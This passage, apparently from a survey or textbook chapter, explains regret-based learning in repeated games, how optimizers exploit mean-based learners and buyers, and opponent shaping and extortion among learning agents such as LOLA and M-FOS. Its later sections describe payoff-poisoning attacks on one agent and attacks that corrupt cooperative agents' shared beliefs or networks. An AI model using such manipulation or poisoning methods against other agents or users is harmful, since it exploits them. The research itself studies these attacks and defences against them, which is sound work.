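max over b of Σₜ [u(aₜ, b) − u(aₜ, bₜ)].

This is the amount by which the best single action, played in every round, would have beaten what the learner did. Swap regret is

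max over π of Σₜ [u(aₜ, π(bₜ)) − u(aₜ, bₜ)],

where π is any rule that replaces each action with another or leaves it alone. Swap regret looks separately at the rounds in which the learner played each action and asks what the best replacement would have earned in just those rounds. An algorithm is no-regret if its average external regret per round shrinks to zero as the game gets longer, whatever the opponent does. It is no-swap-regret if the same holds for swap regret, which is a stronger condition because replacing every action with the same one is a possible swap.

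Both formulas treat the opponent's moves as fixed. A player who always defects against grim trigger therefore has no regret, although it would have earned far more by cooperating. Grim trigger cooperated once and then defected in every later round, and against those moves no fixed action would have earned more. (Policy regret, which takes such reactions into account, comes up with learners designed to cooperate.)

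A learner with low external regret averages close to its security level or better in the long run, because for any sequence of opponent moves, some fixed action would have averaged at least that much.

A common no-regret algorithm is multiplicative weights, also called Hedge or exponential weights. It gives each action a weight that grows by a constant factor for every point the action has earned or would have earned, and it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives a bound of 2h√(ln k / T) on the algorithm's regret per round over T rounds, for k actions with payoffs between 0 and h. With two actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.017. The algorithm has to randomise because an opponent that could predict its next action with certainty could make that action earn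 0 and every other action earn 1.

Multiplicative weights is also "mean-based." A mean-based learner adds up what each action would have earned since the start of the game. If an action's total falls more than γT behind another's, the learner plays that action with probability at most γ, where γ shrinks to zero as the number of rounds T grows. Old rounds count as much as new ones, so an exploiter can use early rounds to mislead the learner in later ones.

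### What the optimizer can and can't get

In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much a player can gain from knowing the learner's rule. They called this player the optimizer.

They proved that, against any no-regret learner, the optimizer can get an average payoff as close as she likes to her Stackelberg payoff V. She plays her Stackelberg mixture in every round, adjusted slightly so that the response she wants is better for the learner than any other by a fixed margin. Each round in which the learner responds differently adds to its regret, so such rounds must become rare. The proof assumes that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated, meaning that no mixture of its other actions does at least as well whatever the optimizer plays.

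They also proved that the optimizer can't average more than V plus an amount that shrinks to zero against a no-swap-regret learner. In the rounds where the learner played some action b, the optimizer's moves form a mixture α. If b were clearly worse against α than another action, the learner would have swap regret, so b must be nearly a best response to α. V is the most the optimizer can get from any mixture paired with a best response to it, so she averages at most about V in those rounds. The same holds for every action the learner played, so she averages at most about V overall.

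Ordinary no-regret learning guarantees the same cap in two kinds of games. In constant-sum games, anything the optimizer gained above V would reduce the learner's payoff by the same amount. In games where the learner has only two actions, it can replace both with the first, replace both with the second, or exchange them. The regret for exchanging them is the sum of the other two regrets, so a no-regret learner with two actions is also a no-swap-regret learner.

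### A learner that pays more

A mean-based learner with three actions can lose this protection. Deng and colleagues proved this with the following game, in which the optimizer chooses the row. The learner's payoff at Top and Left is a small positive number in their version and 0.1 here.

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

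The optimizer wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right, which gives her a payoff of 2. But if she plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives her −2 a round. If she plays Bottom half the time or less, her average payoff is at most 0 whichever column the learner plays. Her Stackelberg payoff is therefore 0.

She can do much better by playing Top for the first half of the game and Bottom for the second. The table shows a 1,000-round game against a simplified mean-based learner that always plays the action with the highest total so far and breaks ties in the optimizer's favor.

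| Rounds | Optimizer plays | Learner plays | Totals for Left, Mid, Right at the end | Optimizer earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 50, −500, 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0, −450, 0 | 0 | −50 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | −450, 0, 0 | 900 | 0 |

After round 500, Mid is the best response in every round, but the learner never plays it because Mid lost 500 points during the first half and its total only catches up as the game ends. The optimizer averages 0.9 points a round, whereas commitment would have earned her 0. A learner using multiplicative weights would shift more gradually between actions, but the result would be nearly the same over a long enough game.

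The learner's guarantee holds throughout. The learner finishes with 0 points, which is also its security level. The best fixed action would have earned 0 as well, so the learner's external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 450, because replacing Right with Mid would have gained it a point in each of the last 450 rounds.

Hartline explains that a no-swap-regret learner avoids this exploitation because it keeps a separate record for each action it takes. The record for Right is empty when the learner starts playing it. That record soon shows that Mid would have given a payoff of 1 in each of those rounds, and it doesn't include the losses Mid would have incurred in the first half.

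Any no-regret algorithm can be used to build a no-swap-regret learner. In a method that Hartline describes, the learner runs one copy of the algorithm for each of its k actions. Each copy learns which action would best replace its own, weighting each round by the probability that the learner played that copy's action. The learner then sets its action probabilities so that they stay the same if it picks a copy with those probabilities and plays the action that copy selects. The bound on regret per round is √k times larger for swap regret than for external regret. With ten actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and a million rounds, the bound is about 0.003 for external regret and 0.010 for swap regret.

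The cap can also take a long time to bind. Hartline gives a game in which the leader earns 1 if she plays Up and the learner plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The learner gets a tiny payoff, say 0.01, if she plays Up and it plays Right, and 0 otherwise. The leader's Stackelberg payoff is 0. But if she plays Up half the time, a learner that keeps playing Left loses only 0.005 a round on average, while she earns 0.5. Until the learner's average regret per round is well below 0.005, the guarantee does little to limit her.

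### How hard the best manipulation is to find

Deng and colleagues treated manipulation as a steering problem. A mean-based learner's next move depends only on the running totals of its actions, so those totals can be treated as a point on a map whose regions show which action is ahead. The optimizer's moves shift the point, and she wants a route that keeps it in profitable regions. In the example, the route goes through Left's region into Right's and stops at the edge of Mid's.

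Finding the best sequence of actions against a learner is hard in large games. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, proved that unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best sequence against a mean-based learner. This holds even when the optimizer knows the learner's rule and may randomise. They built games in which a good sequence would reveal a large set of points in a network with no two connected, and finding such a set is a well-known hard problem. The result gives learners only limited protection, because an exploiter needs only a profitable manipulation, which can be as simple as the one in the three-column game.

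An optimizer can gain much less from a learner in a zero-sum game, because anything it wins above the value of the game adds to the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs optimizer strategies against a family of learners that includes multiplicative weights. Their total gain over T rounds is on the order of max(1/η, ηT), where η is the learning rate. If η is 1/√T, the total gain grows like √T, so the gain per round approaches zero as T grows.

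An optimizer may also be unsure when the game will end or what the learner has observed. In the example, she would have earned nothing if the game had stopped at round 550. *Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) examines how random errors in a learner's payoff records affect the optimizer's gain in zero-sum games. It also describes earlier research on repeated contracts, where uncertainty about the game's length can reduce the advantage of manipulating a learner.

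### Luring a buyer

This kind of manipulation first appeared in the auction setting of *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017). Each round, a seller offers one item to the same buyer, whose value for it changes randomly from round to round. The buyer chooses bids with a no-regret algorithm. The obvious benchmark for the seller is the fixed price that brings in the most revenue.

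Suppose the item is worth 1 to the buyer a quarter of the time, 1/2 a quarter of the time, and 1/4 half the time. Its average value is 0.5, but the most a fixed price can bring in is 0.25 a round, which prices of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 all achieve. Now suppose the seller accepts only bids of 1, and gives the item to the bidder for free in the first 500 rounds but charges 1 for it in the next 500. Once the seller starts charging, a mean-based buyer keeps bidding 1 at each value until the losses at that value cancel out what bidding 1 would have earned at that value during the free rounds.

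| Value | How often | Total for bidding after 500 free rounds | Loss per paid round | Paid rounds before the buyer stops | Average payment over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | 500 | 0 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 250 | 0.50 | 500 | 0.50 |
| 1/4 | 1/2 | 125 | 0.75 | about 167 | 0.17 |

The seller averages 0.33 a round, a third more than any fixed price would bring. Braverman and colleagues showed that the seller can take almost all of the buyer's value by offering many bids and choosing when each one turns from free to expensive. The same auction works for every distribution of values. Cai, Weinberg and colleagues extended the result to several mean-based buyers in *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (2023).

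The auction relies on the buyer bidding more than the item is worth, which never helps a buyer in ordinary first-price and second-price auctions. If the buyer refuses to overbid, the seller can't take everything, but she can still earn more than the best fixed price would bring by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. Braverman and colleagues cite evidence that most bidders in Microsoft's Bing advertising auctions behaved much like no-regret learners, so their model may describe some real markets.

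They also found a no-regret rule that prevents the manipulation. At each value, the buyer considers the available bids and also bidding as it does at a lower value. In the example, a buyer with a value of 1/2 ends with nothing. If it had copied its behaviour at a value of 1/4 and stopped after 167 paid rounds, it would have kept about 167 points. Against a buyer that makes this comparison, the seller can do no better than posting the best fixed price every round.

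### What the Stackelberg cap leaves open

No-swap-regret learning stops an optimizer from getting more than her Stackelberg payoff, but that may already be the highest payoff in the game. In Chicken, for example, both are 0. A no-swap-regret learner facing a driver who always dares would lose 9 points for every crash, so it learns to swerve and gets −1. Bully therefore does as well against this learner as against any other.

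In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a no-regret learner learns to defect in almost every round. Each time it cooperates, it earns 1 or 2 points less than it would have by defecting against the same move, which adds to its regret. It must therefore cooperate in a shrinking share of rounds, even if its partner plays tit for tat and would have cooperated in return.

This also makes a no-regret learner immune to extortion. The adapting target in Press and Dyson's experiment compares the long-run payoffs of whole strategies, so it learns that the extortioner rewards cooperation. A no-regret learner instead compares single actions against the opponent's past moves, where defecting always scores higher. When it faces an extortioner, both players average a payoff of about 1.

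Littman and Stone's experiments suggest that the learner is missing a memory of its own moves. They also tested "Godfather," a generalisation of tit for tat. It offers an outcome that gives both players more than their security levels, and holds the other player to its security level after any refusal. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Godfather averaged 2.95 points against a Q-learner that remembered its own last move, close to the 3 points for mutual cooperation, but 1.38 against a Q-learner without memory. The learner with memory could connect its cooperation with the better treatment that followed.

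Mutual defection can benefit people outside the game. When two sellers set prices, for example, defecting means undercutting the other, and customers benefit. Hartline describes proposals for regulators to treat low regret as evidence that a pricing algorithm is competing rather than colluding.

A target might try to deter a bully by punishing her. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, looked for the punishment that lowers the punisher's own payoff least, assuming that the other player best-responds. In Chicken, this punishment is the same as playing Bully. The punisher dares, the other driver swerves and gets −1, and the punisher gets 0. But if the bully doesn't give way, each crash leaves the punisher 9 points worse off than swerving would have. If both drivers reason this way, each tries to commit first, a problem that arises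 again with agents that can be shown new considerations.

### Choosing a rule without knowing the opponent

A learner often doesn't know its opponent's payoffs. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) studies this case. The learner knows its own payoffs and commits to an algorithm, and its opponent, the optimizer, then chooses a best response to that algorithm. One algorithm Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well against every possible optimizer and clearly better against at least one. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other dominates it.

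"Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games" describes each learning algorithm by its "menu," the set of long-run outcomes that can be brought about by an optimizer, an opponent who knows the algorithm and best-responds to it. An outcome is the share of rounds in which each combination of actions is played. All no-swap-regret algorithms have the same menu, and every no-regret algorithm's menu contains it. No-swap-regret algorithms are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other algorithm does at least as well against every optimizer and better against some. In some games, multiplicative weights and related algorithms are not Pareto-optimal.

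A learner can safely add some outcomes to the no-swap-regret menu. For no-regret menus bounded by finitely many flat faces, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues proved that the larger menu is Pareto-optimal exactly when it has the same worst outcomes for the learner as the original. The manipulation in the three-column game doesn't meet this condition, because it adds an outcome in which the learner gets only its security level. Other additions can be useful, since in some contract problems both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that can be manipulated.

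A learning algorithm can be Pareto-optimal without cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, tit for tat earns 3 a round against an optimizer with the usual payoffs, and a no-swap-regret learner earns 1. But an optimizer with unusual payoffs might want to cooperate whatever the learner does. Against this optimizer, the no-swap-regret learner earns 5 and tit for tat earns 3, so neither algorithm dominates the other.

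*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) shows that low swap regret is both necessary and sufficient to keep an optimizer from averaging more than her Stackelberg payoff. For any learner without it, there is a game in which an optimizer can average more than that. More complicated games require stronger guarantees. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2025) develops one, profile swap regret, that prevents manipulation and is also Pareto-optimal in a broader class of games. In ordinary games, a learner can prevent manipulation and get low regret by best-responding to calibrated forecasts, which match how often the opponent makes each move. *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) finds that when players have limited budgets, calibration still prevents manipulation but no longer gives low regret.

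An optimizer who doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to discover its best responses by trying things out. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) describes a game with M actions in which she can find her Stackelberg strategy reasonably quickly against any no-swap-regret learner, but needs a number of rounds that grows exponentially with M against a mean-based one. A mean-based learner is slow to reveal a new best response because each new test has to outweigh the totals from earlier tests. This reliance on past totals also makes it easy to manipulate. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) shortens the process by giving the optimizer advice about which algorithm the learner uses.

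With several learners, a guarantee that each agent meets on its own may not be enough. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sellers whose algorithms set prices in a marketplace run by a strategic owner. Even if every seller has no swap regret, the owner may gain by changing her strategy over time. The sellers choose their prices independently in each round, but they react to the same history, so she may be able to coordinate their prices in ways that no fixed strategy could.

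Collina and colleagues designed algorithms that protect the sellers jointly, without shared random numbers or knowledge of the owner's payoffs. The protection holds only if every seller follows the plan, but in an extended version, each seller keeps its own no-swap-regret guarantee if another drops out. The algorithms have to compute a Nash equilibrium in every round, and the researchers proved that no efficient method can give the same protection in all games unless equilibria can be computed efficiently. Facing more learners doesn't always help the optimizer. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game in which two no-regret learners leave her with less than her Stackelberg payoff.

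### False payoffs

The results so far assume that the learner sees its true payoffs. *Single-Agent Poisoning Attacks Suffice to Ruin Multi-Agent Learning* (Yao, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can change the payoffs one agent observes. It considers strongly monotone games, which have a single equilibrium that suitable learning algorithms reach over time. By misleading one agent, the attacker can make the whole group settle away from that equilibrium.

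Suppose two firms choose how much to produce at no cost, and the price is 10 minus their total output. In equilibrium, each firm produces 10/3 and earns about 11.1. The attacker changes the profits that the first firm sees, so that its best output always appears to be one unit lower than it is. The first firm then produces 2 and earns 8, while the second produces 4 and earns 16. If the second firm had instead committed to an output in advance, it could have earned at most 12.5, its Stackelberg payoff. False profits can therefore earn the second firm more than commitment would. A no-swap-regret guarantee doesn't protect the first firm, because the firm calculates its regret from the false profits.

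The attack requires little falsification because the attacker has to alter the profits the target sees only while the target is learning. If the first firm tries producing 3 when the second produces 4, it sees a profit of 7 instead of the true 9. Once it produces 2, it sees its true profit of 8, and the attacker no longer changes anything. Yao and colleagues proved that the total amount of falsification grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average per round approaches zero.

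An attacker can mislead a learning algorithm at a lower total cost if the algorithm converges to equilibrium faster. Over T rounds, one algorithm's expected squared distance from equilibrium shrinks like T^(−1/3), and the bound on the attacker's total cost grows like T^(8/9). For a faster algorithm, whose squared distance shrinks like T^(−1/2), the bound grows like T^(5/6). Ignoring constant factors, the bounds over a million rounds are about 215,000 and 100,000. Yao and colleagues also analysed how much falsification the two algorithms can tolerate, and found that lowering the learning rate makes them more robust but slower to reach equilibrium.

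## Agents that shape how their opponents learn

Many machine-learning systems adapt in small steps, much like the target in Press and Dyson's experiment. An agent's behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, and after each batch of games it moves them slightly in the direction that would have improved its payoff. Such an agent is a naive gradient learner if it ignores that its opponent is learning too.

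A naive learner's next update depends on how its opponent just played, so the opponent can choose its actions to influence that update. Researchers call this opponent shaping. Bully and the optimizer in the previous section also steer a learner, but they plan in advance, whereas the agents in this section learn how to steer.

Most of the experiments below use the donation game, in which a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 2. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 2. The security level is 0. Some of the researchers subtract 2 from every payoff, but the scores given here leave out that subtraction.

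### The LOLA update

Suppose an agent always defects when its partner defects, and cooperates a fraction x of the time when its partner cooperates. The partner cooperates with probability y in every round. The agent's average payoff per round is V₁ = 2y − xy, because it gains 2 whenever the partner cooperates and loses 1 whenever it cooperates itself. The partner's average payoff is V₂ = 2xy − y.

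Let x be 0.6 and y be 0.5. Raising x lowers V₁ at a rate of 0.5, so a naive learner lowers x. Once x falls below 1/2, the partner loses by cooperating, so it lowers y as well. Pairs of naive learners usually end up defecting.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an agent that takes the partner's next update into account. The method is known as LOLA. A LOLA agent tries to raise the payoff it will get after the partner has made one naive learning step. Its own update is

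change in θ₁ = δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the two players' parameters, δ and η are step sizes, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are rates of change with respect to θ₁ and θ₂. The first term is the naive learner's update. The second term multiplies ∇₂V₁, which is how much the agent gains when the partner's parameters change, by ∇₁∇₂V₂, which is how much the agent's own parameters affect the direction of the partner's learning. Researchers say that LOLA "differentiates through" the partner's learning step because it calculates how a small change in its own strategy would alter that step.

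In the example, the agent gains 2 − x, or 1.4, per unit increase in y, and each unit of x adds 2 to the partner's incentive to raise y. If η is 0.25, the second term is 1.4 × 2 × 0.25 = 0.7 (leaving out δ, which multiplies both terms). Adding the first term, −0.5, gives 0.2, so the LOLA agent raises x, which gives the partner more reason to cooperate.

For any x between 1/2 and 1, the agent in this example is an extortioner. At x = 0.8, a partner that always cooperates averages 0.6 and the agent averages 1.2. At x = 1, the agent plays tit for tat, and the terms are fair.

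In 50 training runs by Foerster and colleagues, two LOLA agents averaged 0.94 and two naive learners averaged 0.02. The LOLA agents' moves matched tit for tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for the naive learners. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged 0.72 and the naive learner averaged 0.46, still much more than naive learners averaged against each other.

LOLA agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. LOLA agents learned to take their own colour about 80% of the time, while naive learners took coins indiscriminately. The LOLA agents in that test could read each other's parameters. When they had to estimate the parameters from observed moves, the figure fell to about 60%.

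LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is false when the partner also uses LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent acts as if it can shape the other without adapting itself. This can be disastrous in Chicken. In a version where each driver scores −100 in a crash, two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 because each kept driving straight to teach the other to swerve.

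### Shaping over many updates

LOLA also accounts for only one learning step ahead. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole learning process as a game, called a meta-game. In each move of the meta-game, the agent chooses a strategy for the next repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After that game, the partner makes its learning update and the agent chooses again. The agent learns by trial and error to raise its total payoff over 100 updates. The method, M-FOS, doesn't require the partner's learning rule, although in these small games it does take the partner's latest strategy as input.

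The table shows the average scores when different kinds of learner met.

| Pair | First player's average | Second player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner and naive learner | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| LOLA and LOLA | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0.99 | 0.99 |

M-FOS pushed the naive learner below its security level, which a fixed extortioner can't do in this game. It played tit for tat until the learner cooperated reliably, then alternated between extortion and plain defection. The learner adjusts only a little after each game, so it still cooperated in some rounds while M-FOS defected. M-FOS then returned to extortion before the learner stopped cooperating. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) includes this strategy among its security case studies.

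The trick depends on the learner adapting slowly. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a partner that saw M-FOS's next strategy and worked out a best response before playing. M-FOS then settled on a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion and averaged 1.29.

Foerster and colleagues tested whether an agent could exploit LOLA by anticipating its update, and found that both players did slightly worse than two LOLA agents. They left open whether a wider search would find an exploit. Lu and colleagues later trained M-FOS with two search methods. With a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, M-FOS and LOLA ended up cooperating, at 0.97 and 0.98. With a genetic algorithm, which tries many varied strategies and keeps the best, M-FOS found the exploit in the table. A failed attempt to exploit a learner is therefore weak evidence that the learner can't be exploited.

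M-FOS cooperates with copies of itself, but Lu and colleagues had to start each agent with naive partners and gradually replace these with other M-FOS agents. According to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024), training M-FOS against naive learners commonly produces exploitation, while training it against itself produces reciprocity.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, replaced the two levels of M-FOS with a single agent whose memory extends over many games. The agent can see its partner change from one game to the next, which makes it "learning-aware." Their training rule also corrects an imbalance in M-FOS. A naive learner usually updates after a batch of games played in parallel. In a batch of 100 games, one move has about a hundredth of the influence on the update that it would have if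 the learner updated after a single game, but the update affects all 100 games that follow. M-FOS therefore gives the payoff from the current game 100 times too much weight, and the benefit of shaping gets lost. With the corrected rule, agents using a large memory network cooperated with one another and extorted naive learners. With M-FOS's rule, the same networks all learned to defect. Lu and colleagues had avoided the problem by using very simple strategies and exact payoffs.

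*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, a method that extends shaping to more than two agents. It adds a term to an agent's usual learning signal. If the agent's past moves have turned out better for it than expected, the term favours moves that help the other agents. If they have turned out worse, the term favours moves that hurt the other agents.

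### How extortion turns into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain in three steps why shaping can lead self-interested agents to cooperate.

In the first step, a learning-aware agent plays against a naive learner and learns to extort it. This happened even when the agent started out always defecting. Constant defection gains nothing from a partner that can learn to cooperate, so the agent does better by giving enough in return to make cooperation worthwhile for the partner.

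In the second step, two extortioners meet. They defect forever if both keep their strategies fixed, but if both keep learning, each finds that the other rewards cooperation. Suppose each agent cooperates 80% of the time after the other cooperates and never after the other defects. An extra act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 1, but it raises the chance of cooperation in return by 0.8, which adds 1.6 to the agent's expected payoff. Each agent therefore gains by returning cooperation more often and by sometimes cooperating after a defection. The table shows how two such agents change as they adjust both probabilities in the direction that raises their own long-run payoff.

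| | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Share of rounds cooperating | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Halfway | 86% | 14% | 50% | 0.5 |
| End | 100% | 20% | 100% | 1 |

This doesn't work from every starting point. If the two agents initially reciprocate cooperation only 60% of the time, they get stuck cooperating in about 24% of rounds each. By then, forgiveness has narrowed the gap between how they treat cooperators and defectors, and neither gains by cooperating more.

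Two constant defectors can't begin the process because neither rewards the other for cooperating, so the third step calls for a mixed population. Naive learners give shapers a reason to move from defection to extortion, and fellow shapers give them a reason to move from extortion to cooperation. Over 32 training runs, Meulemans and colleagues found that mixed groups learned to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

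The account also explains why LOLA agents cooperate with each other even when there are no naive learners. LOLA simulates a naive partner, but the simulation starts from the real partner's current strategy. After one or two simulated steps, the simulated partner still behaves much like a fellow shaper, so LOLA gets both kinds of pressure at once. After many steps, it behaves like a naive learner, and only the pressure to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues confirmed that LOLA agents stop cooperating with each other when they look many steps ahead. They then froze a LOLA agent trained with 20 steps and paired it with a new naive learner. The agent extorted the learner into cooperating on unfair terms, which showed that the LOLA agents had stopped cooperating because each was trying to extort the other, not because they always defected.

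In a small grid game, players had to clean a polluted river so that apples would grow, and could "zap" each other, which froze the target for a few turns. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning, so the partners were exploited by the stricter standard of a fair share. But the naive partners zapped less and earned more than they did against agents trained with the rival methods.

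### Weis and colleagues' experiment

In the three-step account, the researchers assigned each agent the role of naive learner or shaper by hand. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether the same agent could fill both roles.

Their agents are sequence models, neural networks that take in a history of events and predict or choose what comes next. Training changes a network's parameters, or weights. But a sequence model can also change its behaviour during a single game with its weights fixed, because each new event becomes part of its input. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model may start cooperating after its partner returns cooperation for ten rounds, but it retains nothing about that partner when the next game starts. Weis and colleagues expected an agent that adapts like this to be as easy to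 extort within a game as a naive learner is across many games. Slower changes to its weights between games could teach it to extort others.

The agents played a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In half of its games, a learning agent played another learning agent. In the other half, it played a fixed strategy defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. These probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1. The learner had no information about which kind of partner it faced.

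Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first, A2C, is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes moves more likely when they lead to higher payoffs than expected. The second, Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI), is their own. A PPI agent learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own moves, starting with 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. To choose a move, it uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its usual behaviour towards moves that do better in the simulation. Over 30 phases, it retrains on the games it has played, 20,000 at a time.

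Both methods led the learning agents to cooperate with each other, with results averaged over 10 runs from different random starting points. Weis and colleagues then removed parts of the set-up to see which ones mattered.

| Training | What the learning agents could draw on | Outcome between learning agents |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed population, partners unlabelled | Only the partner's moves | Cooperation |
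| Mixed population, partners labelled | The fixed strategy's exact probabilities, or a label for a learning agent | Mutual defection |
| Learning agents only | Only the partner's moves | Mutual defection |

The second row rules out the simple explanation that the agents learned to cooperate from the friendlier fixed strategies, because those strategies were still present. An agent that knows from the start what it is facing doesn't need to work it out during the game, so its partner has little to shape. The third row is a less clean comparison for PPI, because Weis and colleagues also replaced its early training games with purely random moves.

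The researchers tested the mechanism in separate steps. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to identify each strategy and best-respond to it within a game. Then they froze the agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during a game, and the new agent learned to extort it.

The size of the gain depended on the method. The PPI extortioner averaged about 0.9, more than its target but slightly less than the 1 it would have received from mutual cooperation. The A2C exploiter averaged about 1.25. Weis and colleagues suggest that the frozen PPI agent may have been harder to exploit, or A2C may have found a better exploiter. The A2C agent's irregular play looked more like an attack on one particular learner's weaknesses than steady extortion.

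Finally, they took two agents that had learned to extort and trained them against each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other within a game, and the updates to their weights then reinforced that cooperation. The PPI agents went on to cooperate, while the A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first but returned to defection in some runs. The full mixed training was more reliable. Early in that training, the agents also went through this sequence within single games, first trying to extort each other and then cooperating more as the game went on.

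Weis and colleagues argue that their approach could scale to current large AI models, which already learn in context and train on varied data. Their experiments used small networks and one two-player game. A later section covers *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which tests shaping between language models.

### When only one side can shape

Adapting to others exposes an agent to extortion, but these results complicate the idea that it should protect itself by refusing to adapt. If none of the agents adapts to its partner, none has a reason to offer better terms, and in Weis and colleagues' experiment the learning agents defected in that case. An adaptable agent is protected by its ability to shape its partner in return.

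The frozen agent in that experiment lacked this ability. It could give in during a game, but it couldn't learn from one game to the next that giving in lowered its payoff. But being frozen helps an extortioner, as with Press and Dyson's player who has gone to lunch. Whether freezing helps an agent depends on whether it fixes the agent's own demands or stops the agent from learning to resist its opponent's.

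An agent that adapts faster than its partner can also do worse as a result. Naive learners update after every batch of games, while the agents that exploit them change their overall approach much more slowly. Hosts that adapted more slowly in Hilbe and colleagues' simulations gained in a similar way. In Chicken, though, committing quickly is an advantage. LOLA starts daring after its first update, and in Lu and colleagues' tests it averaged 0.87 against M-FOS, which began with a random strategy and averaged −0.94. When M-FOS could also choose its opening strategy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5, less than the −1 LOLA could have guaranteed itself by swerving.

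An agent can also gain an advantage from information about its partner. LOLA normally needs the partner's parameters, and M-FOS reads the partner's strategy in the small games, so an agent without this access can't use either method directly. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as a learning rule that uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. They call it DUOS. In training, 40% of the weight went to games against copies of DUOS, 40% to games against naive learners, and the rest to games against partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

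They then added a defence. In each of six rounds, they trained new exploiters against the current rule and continued training the rule against a population that included those exploiters. The exploiters had better information than DUOS, since they could see its current strategy and chose their own after it had updated. In tournaments against earlier shaping methods across five games, DUOS had the highest average score, both overall and when playing against itself.

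Lee and colleagues added the extra training because a good tournament result doesn't show that DUOS can withstand an exploiter designed to beat it. They also chose the mixture of exploiters by how much each one hurt DUOS, a criterion that can favour saboteurs in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When two copies of DUOS met in training, each was credited with the average of their payoffs, so their cooperation is weaker evidence than Weis and colleagues' results that purely self-interested agents will learn to cooperate.

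### Attacks on what makes agents cooperate

An attacker may not need to influence a partner's learning through ordinary play. In a preliminary draft, *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) argued that features added to help agents cooperate can become targets, and described three examples.

Some agents keep a "public belief," an estimate of everyone's private information based on what all of them have seen. This belief helps them coordinate, but an attacker can corrupt it even if the attacker can't change what the agents observe. Other agents deal with large groups by responding to the average of what everyone sees or does. Shifting one observation out of 100 by 0.01 moves the average by 0.0001, but shifting all of them moves it by 0.01, and each change may be too small to notice. Some agents choose between a cooperative and a defecting strategy, and an attacker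 could alter an agent's network just enough to make it choose defection more often.

Fujimoto and Pedersen tested only the attack on beliefs. Two players each held one of 12 items, exchanged one message each, and then had to request matching trades. After about 1,000 rounds of training, players with undisturbed beliefs found the best policy in nearly all runs. Players whose beliefs the attacker altered found it much less often, and larger changes generally did more damage. The test used only five runs per condition, and the attacker had full access to the players' networks. The changes were also large, since the smallest setting was 0.3 for beliefs that range from 0 to 1.

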